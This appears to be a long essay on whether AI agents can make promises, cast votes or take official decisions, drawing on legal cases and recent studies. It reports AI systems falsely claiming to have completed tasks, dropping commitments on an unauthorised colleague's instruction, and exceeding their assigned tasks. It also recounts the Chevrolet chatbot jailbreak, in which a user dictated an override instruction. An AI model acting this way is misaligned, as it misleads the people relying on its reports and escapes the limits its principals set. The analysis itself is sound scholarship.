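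In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) find serious arguments for and against the view that chatbots can assert things, and look for a middle position. Tiehen mentions their idea of a "proto-assertion", which is like an assertion but less demanding. A proto-promise is harder to imagine, because Lewis either has a right to the email or does not.

If the sceptics are right, people are receiving apparent promises that nobody has made. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. Anyone can ask who was to blame when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but the complaint about a broken promise belongs to the promisee. Löhr imagines a future Amazon Alexa that learns from its owner, promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and then doesn't. Löhr thinks the owner can't hold Amazon to the promise, because Amazon had said that Alexa would make mistakes while it learned,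 and the device isn't defective. The owner can't blame the engineers either, because they could neither predict nor control what Alexa would say.

Löhr concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do. Löhr prefers the first option. But we often use words for speech without holding anything responsible, as when we say that dark clouds promise rain or that a clock tells the time. If nobody promised to buy the product, Alexa's owner may have a complaint about misleading software or no complaint at all, and neither would be puzzling.

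### Behaviour, uptake and proxies

One could look for the missing intention in what an agent does. If the supplier's agent says it will write by Thursday, sets itself a reminder, checks where the lorry is and sends the email, it has behaved as if it intended to write. On some accounts, to have an intention is to be disposed to act in these ways. Tiehen also discusses a proposal by Mitchell Green and Jan Michel to require only that the speaker has an objective, which software more plausibly has than an intention.

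Whether an AI agent can promise depends partly on how it behaves. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises of later action that nothing in an agent's tools or set-up could carry out. For example, a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes to it. They gave language models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely reported success in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, did so in 4.4%, though it also judged the responses. Even when the right tool was available, every model sometimes made a promise without using it.

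A person can promise something they are unable to do. Someone who offers you a lift, not knowing that their car has just been stolen, has still made a promise and owes you an explanation. The reply that an AI agent's intention is a disposition to act has more trouble with an agent that promises a reminder and doesn't set one, though it easily could, because that agent lacks the disposition.

One might instead say that the agent promised because Lewis took its email as a promise. Philosophers call this uptake, but Cousens points out in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games* that most of them define it as recognising the speaker's intention, which brings back the original problem. People who can't tell whether a human wrote an email must then either stop treating promises by email as promises or accept that software makes promises.

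Cousens suggests a way that promises made by email could still count as promises. An utterance would get its force from what it adds to the "conversational score", roughly a running record of who has said what. The sentence about the lorry would then add a commitment to the score whether or not anyone intended it. But the score would still have to show who is committed. If it lists the software, and software can't owe anything, nobody is bound by the commitment.

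Many philosophers therefore think chatbots speak for someone else. Löhr quotes Philip Nickel, who calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise and says the responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel think chatbots speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. That seems wrong in the chairs example, because the engineers who trained the model have promised Lewis nothing about lorries. The supplier put the agent in touch with her, so the promise is more plausibly the supplier's.

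Speech by proxy fully explains the promise about broken chairs. It explains the promise about old chairs only if a further rule treats the agent's unauthorised words as the supplier's, as apparent authority can do with a human representative. It interprets "I promise to write to you" as the supplier's promise that the agent will write, which is probably what Lewis would want.

The proxy view may also explain why Löhr's Alexa case is awkward. The supplier uses its agent to talk to Lewis, but Alexa's owner uses Alexa to do their own shopping. If Alexa speaks for whoever deploys it, its promise to its owner is the owner's promise to themselves. Thomas Hobbes thought such promises bind nobody, because "he that can bind, can release".

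### Air Canada and the one-dollar Chevrolet

Two well-known chatbot cases bear on whether software can promise, though they may not settle it. In one of them, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes a message from the website's chatbot that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The message linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within the week, but the airline would not pay.

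The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided for Moffatt because of negligent misrepresentation, a tort (a type of wrong) that doesn't depend on a promise or a contract. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 dollars including interest and fees.

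Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and said it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. Nobody thinks a static page can make promises of its own, so the airline would have lost whether or not its chatbot could. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was. The chatbot had misdescribed the airline's policy without explicitly promising anything.

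In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline was liable because Moffatt had relied on its chatbot's false statement about reduced fares. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, which put Moffatt in roughly the same position as a kept promise would have. Even if nobody made a promise, a company can therefore owe about as much for its software's false statement as it would for breaking one.

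Murphy quotes a similar moral principle from Scanlon, that someone who intentionally or negligently leads another person to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent significant loss if it doesn't happen. Murphy thinks negligence is too low a standard, and would require the speaker to have been at least reckless. He imagines Bruce Springsteen casually telling a stranger that he will tour Australia, after which thousands of fans see the news online and buy expensive flights. If Springsteen then changes his mind, Murphy doesn't think he owes them their fares. That seems right for Springsteen, but a company that invites customers to ask its software questions has asked them to rely on the answers.

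Suppose Lewis cancels a £300 collection of the old chairs because of the agent's email, and has to pay £400 for another at short notice. The supplier plausibly owes her the extra £100. If she made no plans, she has lost nothing by relying on the email, but she could still expect the supplier to take the chairs away if it had promised to. English law probably wouldn't enforce the supplier's promise as a contract, since she had already bought the new chairs and gave nothing in return for it. She might also find it harder than Moffatt did to show misrepresentation, because the agent's email was about what the supplier would do in future.

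The other case dates from December 2023, when Chris Bakke told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a Chevrolet Tahoe and said his maximum budget was one dollar. The chatbot replied that it was a deal and a legally binding offer. Bakke didn't get the car, and no court ruled on the exchange.

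A judge would probably have found no contract. It is hard to find a promise either, since Bakke didn't expect to get the Tahoe and had dictated the crucial words himself. If he had persuaded a human salesperson to play the same game, we would say she was joking. She would have promised nothing despite having every human mental capacity, so the chatbot's failure to promise doesn't show that it lacked any of them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats chatbot speech as make-believe. That describes Bakke's game well, but Moffatt was not pretending and bought real tickets.

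### A deposit, a guarantor or a record

Suppose the supplier wants Lewis to be able to count on the Thursday email. It could deposit £500 with an escrow company, which would pay her if the lorry was late and no email came. This would give her some protection, but the agent would have nothing to lose, because the money is the supplier's. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a duty to keep a contract meant only a prediction that you would have to pay damages if you broke it. On that view, the deposit gives Lewis nearly everything a promise could. But Owens would say it doesn't give her authority over whether the email gets sent, since the supplier can choose to forfeit the £500 instead.

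The supplier could instead act as guarantor and promise to pay if its agent fails to write. But a guarantee normally backs someone else's obligation. If the agent owes Lewis nothing, there is nothing to guarantee, and the supplier has made a valid promise of its own without turning the agent's words into a promise.

A persistent record of commitments might do more, because it can change how an agent behaves. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could keep track of who may cancel a promise. In its simulated workplace, an assistant promises one team member to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. Only that person, or someone authorised by them or by company policy, can release the assistant from it.

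Without a stated policy on who may cancel a promise, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out its promise in 69% of runs after the promisee had directly cancelled it. A larger model from the same family never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an unauthorised colleague told it to. When Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep a written ledger of their commitments, four stopped carrying out cancelled promises. A one-paragraph policy also helped. GPT-6 Luna responded correctly in 49% of cases with the policy alone and in 83% with both the policy and the ledger.

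Keeping track of releases matters because releases are one way promises differ from predictions. Lewis can release somebody from a promise to write to her, but she can't release a forecaster from a forecast. Promises also still hold when plans change. If another customer needs the agent's attention on Thursday, a forecaster could blamelessly revise the forecast to say that Lewis will probably not get an email. Someone who had promised would still owe her one, unless she agreed to do without it or they had a good enough excuse. An agent with a reliable ledger would behave more like the person who had promised.

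If customers could see the ledger, and the agent adjusted its conduct to protect its standing with them, it would also meet two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions for sanctions. It would still fail the remaining condition, that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. The loss would be bad for the supplier, which would lose customers, but not for the agent, unless AI agents come to have interests of their own.

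For Gilbert and de Kenessey, behaving the right way might be most of what such an agent needs to make a promise. On Raz's view, it would still lack the interests that give people the power to promise, and Lewis would have only a very reliable prediction. Conventionalists could say that we decide whether an entry in the ledger counts as a promise. But we would also have to decide who is accountable to Lewis when no email arrives. If that is always the supplier, it makes more sense to say that the supplier promised.

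## Voting and deciding in an office

If an AI agent's promise is really the supplier's, the customer loses little, because any supplier can make promises. Votes are harder to reassign. Suppose a passer-by walks into the tennis club's committee meeting and raises a hand to vote. The vote doesn't count, however sensible the passer-by's opinion is. The committee can't count it as the vote of Ruth, the treasurer, either, because she has only one vote and may have already used it.

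Rules about votes and official decisions give power to only a few people, who are elected or appointed, and often require them to use it themselves. Shareholders who elected a director for her thirty years in banking may well object if her nephew votes in her place, whereas a supplier doesn't mind whether a firm's purchasing manager or her deputy picks the chairs. Lawyers call a duty non-delegable if its holder can't pass it on. A director with such a duty can ask an assistant or an AI agent to summarise the papers for a meeting, but she has to make up her own mind.

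### Casting, carrying and choosing

Suppose the club's committee is voting on whether to resurface the courts, and Tom, the secretary, is ill. Ruth casts her own vote. She may also hand the chair a note from Tom that reads "I vote yes". Or Tom may have told her to cast his vote however she thinks best.

An agent needs a seat on the committee to cast its own vote. It doesn't need one to deliver a note with Tom's vote, and if the club accepts votes by post, a postman can do that. To decide for Tom how to vote, it needs a rule that lets committee members appoint a proxy, someone who votes in their place. Many committees have no such rule because the voters elected a particular person, not whoever that person trusts.

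An AI agent is best suited to delivering a vote that someone else has already decided. If Tom tells his agent to email his "yes" to the chair, Tom has voted. But an agent can start deciding the vote without anyone noticing. Suppose Tom says, "Vote yes if it costs less than £20,000," and the contractor's quote is £18,000 before tax and £21,600 after. A human messenger would probably ring Tom to ask which figure he meant. If the agent chooses the figure itself, it has decided how Tom votes, even though his instruction looked complete.

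### SKAI's seat on the board

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund, of which the government is the sole shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as the region's first digital independent board member "with voting rights". SKAI uses a Kazakh-language model, runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies, and analyses the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI was to vote on strategy, finance and governance.

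The news agency Fergana mentions two precedents. A Hong Kong investment firm gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on its investments in 2014, and an Abu Dhabi company appointed Aiden Insight to its board in 2024 as an observer without a vote. An observer causes few legal problems because it has no vote that could be invalid.

Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies provides that "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, examined whether Samruk-Kazyna, a fund governed by a separate statute, could avoid this rule. The fund's statute applies the general company law unless it provides otherwise, and it has no rule about who can be a director.

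When an association of minority shareholders wrote to the fund, the fund relied on a provision of its statute under which the board consists of a chairperson and members "elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". Ospanov answers that this establishes who elects the board but not who is eligible to serve on it. That seems right. The tennis club's members may elect the treasurer, but that doesn't mean they can elect someone the club's rules exclude. Ospanov adds that the fund's reading might also let it elect companies as directors, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow.

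The fund's reporting is also hard to reconcile with its reply. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a chapter of its sustainability report, says that the criteria for electing board members follow the law on joint stock companies, which contains the natural-person rule. The same chapter lists SKAI among the board's eight members but counts only four directors, all human, as independent, although the fund had notified the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director.

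The national railway company, which the fund owns, gives a third description in its 2026 draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange. The part headed *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed to improve transparency and decision-making, and doesn't mention a vote. "Additional" could mean a seventh full member beside six humans, or an extra participant who isn't counted. The second reading would be safer for investors, but it is hard to reconcile with "voting rights".

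Ospanov also raises the rule that a director may not delegate the job. Software can't collect its papers or sign a ballot without staff, and a court might regard their help as delegation. This objection is weaker than the one about natural persons. A blind director whose assistant marks the ballot as she asks hasn't delegated her job, because the assistant only records her vote. The same could be true of an employee who copies SKAI's answer onto a ballot.

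Whether a vote recorded for SKAI is SKAI's own depends on how the answer was produced. An employee who asks SKAI to assess a bond issue and records its recommendation to vote against has plausibly conveyed SKAI's vote. But if the employee asks for the best case for approval and then records a "yes", the employee made the decision. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people will write SKAI's prompts and that the public will never learn how they framed them.

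It is also unclear exactly what the government elected. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, the fund uses the name SKAI for a family of AI tools, including a data platform. A human director remains the same person even after changing their mind about everything, but if engineers replace the language model behind SKAI, the shareholder may need to hold another election, or it may be enough that the new software has the old name. Company law does not settle this because its rules are based on the assumption that directors are people.

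### A board that splits three to three

At its first board meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge. Someone who was not a director could have presented the same figures. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes the report and the instructions that followed the meeting, but does not mention a vote.

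According to *Board of Directors and its Committees* in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. The attendance table doesn't show how anyone voted. The board decides by simple majority. In 2025 it held five meetings in person and 16 by absentee vote, in which members return ballots. At least one of SKAI's six meetings must therefore have been an absentee vote. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether it counts towards the quorum, the minimum number of ballots needed for a valid vote.

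Whether SKAI's vote is valid matters most when the humans disagree. In April 2026, after a director had left, the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026) put the board at "seven people", which must include SKAI as well as the six humans. Suppose those seven vote on the terms of a bond issue, and the humans split three to three, with the prime minister, who chairs the board, voting in favour.

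| SKAI's vote | If it counts | If it doesn't count | If it doesn't count and the chair has a casting vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the bonds | 4–3, approved | 3–3, not approved | 3–3, approved by the chair |
| Against the bonds | 3–4, rejected | 3–3, not approved | 3–3, approved by the chair |

If SKAI votes for the bonds and the chair has no casting vote, the bond issue depends on the software's vote. If SKAI votes against them, the bonds fail whether its vote counts or not, unless the chair has a casting vote, which would matter only if SKAI's vote were invalid. The fund's change of head in December 2026, reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026), doesn't affect this arithmetic.

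SKAI's membership could also affect whether a unanimous decision is valid. Suppose an absentee vote is valid only if more than half the members return ballots in time. A board of six or seven members would then need four ballots. If only three humans and SKAI return ballots, all voting "yes", the board lacks a quorum and the decision is void unless SKAI is a member.

When at least four of the six humans vote in favour, though, the decision has a majority with or without SKAI. A court could then ignore the seventh vote, unless it thought that an ineligible member's presence made the meeting invalid. In English law, section 161 of the Companies Act 2006 keeps a person's acts as a director valid even if their appointment later turns out to have been defective. The rule protects outsiders, who can't be expected to investigate every director. It may not apply here, because it refers to a "person"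 and SKAI was already known to be software when it was appointed.

Few people could challenge the board's decisions in court in Kazakhstan. According to Ospanov, a director who voted against a decision or did not take part can challenge it if it breaches the statute or the company's charter, and so can a shareholder whose interests it harms. The fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. The fund's bondholders are neither directors nor shareholders, and Ospanov advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision. If nobody sues, the board will probably go on treating SKAI as a member, and the legal doubt will matter mainly to those who have to factor it into a price.

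### Proxies for shareholders

Shareholders have much more freedom than directors to let others vote for them. A director has to consider the interests of the company, but a shareholder can generally vote for selfish reasons or not at all. Under section 324 of the Companies Act 2006, a shareholder may appoint "another person" as a proxy, and the proxy must follow any instructions the shareholder gives.

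Suppose the conference firm owns 10,000 shares in a listed furniture maker that is voting on a merger. If the firm names its AI agent as proxy on the form, the appointment is probably invalid, because the agent isn't a person. The firm can avoid this problem by naming the chair of the meeting as its proxy and having the agent mark "for" or "against" on the form. The proxy is then a person with an instruction to follow. If the agent marks "for", the furniture maker counts 10,000 votes for the merger, whether or not anyone at the firm thought about it.

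An AI agent can therefore choose how shares are voted even where it can't be the proxy. Large investment managers have a strong reason to use software this way because they have to vote at thousands of companies, many of which hold their annual meetings in the same few weeks. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop relying on outside advisers for its votes at American companies and use an in-house AI system instead. The system makes recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers, who remain responsible for the votes.

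The managers vote their clients' shares, so they have duties to those clients. If an AI system recommends a bad merger and a manager approves the recommendation without reading it, the client may have a claim against the manager, but the company still counts the vote. The duty to vote carefully is a regulative rule, and breaking it doesn't undo the vote. Otherwise no company could announce a result until it had investigated how every investor decided.

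### Delegates on a blockchain

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money and counts its votes with programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Token holders usually get one vote per token. Few of them want to study every proposal, so they can delegate their votes to somebody who does.

In a common design, the process has four steps:

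1. A token holder sends the voting program a message that names a delegate. The program identifies the delegate by an address, which is a string of characters, and not by a name.
2. When someone makes a proposal, the program works out how many votes each address had at a fixed moment. Buying tokens after that moment gives nobody extra votes on the proposal.
3. The delegate sends a vote, signed with the secret cryptographic key that belongs to the address. The program checks the signature and adds that address's votes to the total.
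4. If the proposal gets enough votes, the program can carry it out, for example by paying out the money.

No step requires the delegate to be human. Suppose a proposal to spend $200,000 on a new website has 1.1 million votes in favour and 1.2 million against, and an AI agent controls an address with 300,000 delegated votes. If the agent votes in favour, the proposal passes by 1.4 million to 1.2 million. The code counts the agent's votes as it would count a person's, so the agent doesn't need a human to sign for it.

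A DAO's voting program would also count a thief's vote. If Ruth were a delegate and her cheque-forging nephew copied her key, the program would treat his vote as hers, because it doesn't distinguish the ability to cast a vote from the legal power to do so.

The group may also have rules outside its code. Members can adopt a written constitution that requires delegates to be human, and many DAOs have set up ordinary companies or foundations to sign contracts for them. Under such a constitution, the AI agent's vote might be invalid even though the program counts it and pays for the website. The members would then have to recover the money some other way. To enforce the rule at the moment of voting, they would need a program that can check it, and a program that receives only signed messages can't determine whether a human wrote them.

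### Voting in public elections

Public elections give voters the least freedom to delegate. Under Germany's Federal Elections Act, people may vote only once and must do so personally, which means they can vote by post but can't have a representative vote for them. Voters who can't read or who have a disability can get help, but only technical help in expressing a choice they have made and stated themselves.

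Other countries have different rules. In the United States, federal law lets voters who need help because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write bring anyone they choose except their employer or an agent of their employer or union. British voters can appoint a proxy to vote for them at the polling station, and nothing prevents them from letting the proxy decide how to vote. But the proxy has to be a person who is old enough and otherwise eligible, so software cannot be a proxy.

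Strict limits on delegating votes have good reasons behind them. Every citizen gets one vote regardless of wealth or expertise, and this equality would mean little if a few popular delegates cast most of the votes. Votes would also be easier to buy or coerce if people could hand them over openly. Both reasons apply even if AI agents are good at politics. An agent that understood every party's tax policy better than the voter did would still have no vote of its own and no permission to choose for her.

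Suppose a blind voter in Germany tells an AI agent the name of her candidate, and the agent marks her postal ballot. If the law allowed software to do a helper's job, this would be the right kind of help. Asking the agent to pick whichever candidate best matches her emails from the past year would not be, even if it picked the candidate she would have chosen. But she could ask a chatbot for a recommendation and then vote for that candidate herself. This is an ordinary vote, since the law requires the voter to make the choice but doesn't require her to have good reasons or think for long.

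### The letter in *Pintarich*

Officials, like directors, hold powers that others lack, but the public usually learns of their decisions through letters that computers help to write. An Australian court had to rule on the effect of such a letter when it granted something no official had decided to grant.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich, who had filed several tax returns late, owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and an official called Ian Celantano received the request. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes a phone call that Pintarich and Celantano understood differently. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled hearing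 that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer generated the text. The letter, in the Deputy Commissioner's name, contained an agreement to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano didn't read it before it went out and later couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. His payment was $17,352.68 more than the tax Celantano had recorded.

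In May 2015 the office demanded another $344,604.90 in interest. By August the amount had risen to $361,222.47, and the office told Pintarich that the December letter had been "issued in error". After a further request, it cancelled part of the interest in 2016. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already cancelled nearly all of it in 2014 and had no power to decide again.

He lost by two judges to one. All three agreed that the letter, read naturally, accepted the lump sum in full settlement. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. In their view, such a decision required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was the outward expression, but neither Celantano nor anyone else with authority had reached a conclusion about the interest.

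Celantano had the power to cancel the debt, but the letter did not do so because he had not made that decision in his mind. He believed he could cancel no more than $75,000, but that limit came from an internal policy, and his legal authority had no monetary limit. If he had read the letter, approved of it and sent it on purpose, he would have broken the policy, but Pintarich would apparently have been free of the debt.

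Courts don't look for such a thought when deciding whether a farmer's thumbs-up made a contract. The Australian majority used an objective test to interpret the letter, but considered the official's actual thinking to determine whether the decision it announced existed. Pintarich tried to add a contract argument on appeal, but the court held that he had raised it too late.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because agencies already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision, a test that would exclude, for example, a tax demand from a dog catcher. Celantano's letter passed the test because the office had assigned him the request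 and he had authority to grant it.

Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking. He thought the official couldn't later claim that such a letter was not a decision, though there might be procedures for correcting it. A court's order is also a decision even if its wording doesn't match what the judge meant. He also found it artificial for the office to stand by the letter's payment deadline while disowning the rest.

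The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair and could leave people unsure whether to trust official letters, but thought such cases were "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted that. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, agrees with him and cites a journalist's count of 29 provisions that let computers decide for federal officials. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal, so the ruling stood.

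The majority had a better argument in the statute than in the general definition of a decision. The statute let the Commissioner cancel interest on late payments only if "satisfied" of certain things, for example that special circumstances made cancellation fair and reasonable. Being satisfied is a state of mind, and nobody had reached it. The majority mentioned this but didn't rely on it. Kerr answered that nothing on the face of the letter showed that anything was missing. This is the point that matters to a taxpayer or a bank, because they can see only the letter.

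Suppose an AI agent at the tax office reads an application, weighs the reasons and sends a letter cancelling the interest, without any official looking at the case. Celantano at least reached a conclusion about the payment date, but here no human has reached any conclusion. On the majority's reasoning, there is therefore no decision unless a court is willing to call the agent's processing mental. The same would be true if the agent refused the application. An applicant who was refused could then insist that the office had yet to decide, and one who was granted a cancellation could lose it at any time. On Kerr's test, both letters would be decisions, which people could rely on or challenge.

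### Statutes that let computers decide

Parliaments can avoid the problem with a deeming rule, a provision under which the law treats one thing as another. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, which dates from 2001, lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions under the minister's control. If a program makes a decision under such an arrangement, the minister "is taken to have" made it. With i for the program and j for the minister, the rule has a familiar form:

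(Eᵢ decide and arrangement) ⇒ₛ Eⱼ decide

This is the equivalent, for officials, of the rule that treated the AI agent's click as the conference firm's. It also removes most of the difficulty about mental processes. Courts avoid readings that make a statute pointless, so they are unlikely to accept the objection that a decision requires a mind and a program therefore makes no decision to attribute to the minister. On that reading, the section would never apply.

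A deeming rule covers only what it describes. Even if a similar rule had applied to interest on tax, it might not have helped Pintarich, because the office had set up its template software to write letters, and nobody had arranged for it to decide who should pay interest. An AI agent that goes beyond its assigned task would raise the same problem. If the minister has arranged for it to check whether visa applications are complete, and it starts refusing the weak ones, those refusals are outside the arrangement, so they don't count as the minister's decisions.

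Deeming a program's decision to be the minister's does not make it correct. If a program refuses a visa because it has misread a birth date, the law treats the minister as having refused it, and the applicant can seek review as if an official had made the same mistake. The Migration Act also lets the minister replace some decisions made while a program was malfunctioning, but only with decisions that are better for the applicant, so the minister cannot use this power against someone who received a visa through a computer error. Pintarich, who received good news through a computer error, had no such protection.

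British law reaches a similar result for human officials without a statute. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company objected that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that ministers can't make every decision themselves, so a decision by a responsible official is the minister's own. It justified this on the ground that the minister answers to Parliament for choosing suitable officials. It is uncertain whether that reasoning extends to software, but for social security, the Social Security Act 1998 allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the minister's decisions.

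Two recent reforms regulate automated decisions without changing whose decisions they are. From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations and federal agencies to explain in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in decisions that could significantly affect people. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes earlier limits on fully automated decisions but requires safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. If an Australian agency fails to update its privacy policy, it breaks the rule, but its visa refusals presumably still count as its decisions.

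Germany's general statute on administrative procedure restricts the count-as rule itself. An authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if another law permits this and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. This would suit a fixed fee for a permit, but it would not let a machine decide Pintarich's request on its own, because somebody has to judge whether cancelling $335,000 of interest is fair.

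## When legal effect and real-world effect come apart

An act's institutional effect is the change it makes, under the rules, to people's rights, duties, powers or status. This usually comes with a practical result. For example, a firm that validly orders chairs normally gets them. But an act can also have either effect without the other, or neither. Joseph Pintarich borrowed money and paid the Australian tax office because of a letter that turned out to have no legal effect.

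| | The usual result follows | The usual result does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The act has institutional effect | The conference firm's AI agent accepts an open offer for 500 chairs, and the chairs arrive | The agent accepts an open offer, but the supplier's lorry never comes |
| The act lacks institutional effect | A former employee's AI agent orders 500 chairs with a stolen password, and the supplier delivers them to the firm | The agent's acceptance sticks in the outbox, and nobody delivers anything |

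If the firm has a contract but the supplier doesn't deliver the chairs, a court can bring the firm closer to what it was promised by making the supplier pay damages. If the supplier delivers chairs when there is no contract, it can usually take them back. The legal position may also change to fit the facts, as when the firm knowingly uses the chairs and then has to pay for them.

### A model with two layers

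In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, published in October 2026, the computer scientists Andrea Marino, Giovanni Sileno, Thomas van Binsbergen and Tom van Engers propose a way to find such mismatches in a system before anybody uses it. They describe the system in two layers, one for what the parties can do and one for their powers and duties.

The operational layer is a Petri net, a type of diagram for processes in which several parties act independently. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which here represent actions. An action is possible only if certain places hold enough tokens, and performing it removes tokens from some places and adds them to others. If selling uses up the only token in the "goods" place, nobody can sell the same goods twice. A marking, written M, is the arrangement of tokens at a given moment.

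The diagram also specifies which parties are capable of each action. Party a has the ability to do action t at M if a is one of the parties capable of t and M contains every token that t needs. A party that has an ability doesn't have to use it.

The institutional layer is a list, I, of the powers and duties that are currently in force. It might contain pow(broker, sell), the broker's power to sell, and duty(broker, sell), the broker's duty to sell. Each rule names an action and a power or duty that starts or ends when somebody performs that action. If Act(t) contains everything that action t starts and Deact(t) everything that it ends, the list after t is

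I′ = (I without Deact(t)) together with Act(t)

The rules therefore update the second layer whenever the first one changes. This adds an account of time, which the logics of "counts as" lacked.

With both layers in place, Marino and colleagues can define three faults:

- A power is ungrounded if its holder has no way to exercise it, either now or at any later stage that the process could reach.
- A duty is ungrounded if its holder has no way to discharge it, now or later.
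- An ability is illegitimate if a party can perform an action now but has no power that covers it.

A broker's power to sell isn't ungrounded just because the broker is still waiting for instructions, since they may still come. An ability, however, must be supported by a power from the moment it exists. If several actions would exercise a power or discharge a duty, only one of them has to be possible for the power or duty to be grounded.

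### A broker, an owner and a creditor

The paper's example is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection that its owner had left with a shop to sell. In the example, an owner entrusts goods to a broker, who has the power to sell them for the owner. The owner can instruct the broker to sell and can end the arrangement. A creditor of the broker can have the broker declared bankrupt and then seize the goods.

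| Action | Who can do it | What it starts | What it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Owner | Broker's duty to sell | Owner's power to instruct |
| Sell | Broker | Nothing | Broker's duty to sell |
| Terminate | Owner | Nothing | Broker's power to sell, owner's power to terminate |
| Bankrupt | Creditor | Creditor's power to seize | Broker's power to sell, creditor's power to bankrupt |
| Seize | Creditor | Nothing | Creditor's power to seize |

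To sell, the broker needs an instruction, the goods, and a token showing that the mandate is still active. Each of the three faults then results from a different sequence of actions.

If the broker sells the goods on the owner's instructions, no rule ends the broker's power to sell them. That power is now ungrounded, meaning that it still exists although the goods are gone. This does little harm on its own, but a computer system that relied on the list might wrongly show the goods as available.

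If the owner instructs the broker and the creditor then bankrupts the broker, the broker loses the legal power to sell. But the goods are still on the shelf, and only termination uses up the mandate token, so the broker can still sell them illegitimately. This is the most dangerous of the three faults because a customer could leave with goods that the creditor was entitled to seize.

If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker has a duty to sell goods that somebody else holds. The duty is ungrounded, and the owner might accuse the broker of breaching it.

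Nobody has misbehaved in any of these sequences. The parties act independently and in no fixed order, and whether a fault appears depends on that order. A designer who checked each rule separately could easily miss such a fault.

### A revoked mandate and a live payment key

Firms that use AI agents can create the broker's second problem for themselves. Suppose Maya Lewis, the conference firm's purchasing manager, has authorised the firm's AI agent to pay invoices. The agent pays with a key, a secret code that the firm's bank accepts. On Friday morning Lewis notices that the agent has been paying some invoices twice, so she withdraws its authority. The technician who manages the keys is busy until the evening.

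| Time | What happens | Can the agent pay? | Has it the power to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:59 | Nothing yet | Yes | Yes |
| 9:00 | Lewis withdraws the agent's authority | Yes | No |
| 12:00 | The agent pays a £4,000 invoice | Yes | No |
| 17:00 | The technician disables the key | No | No |

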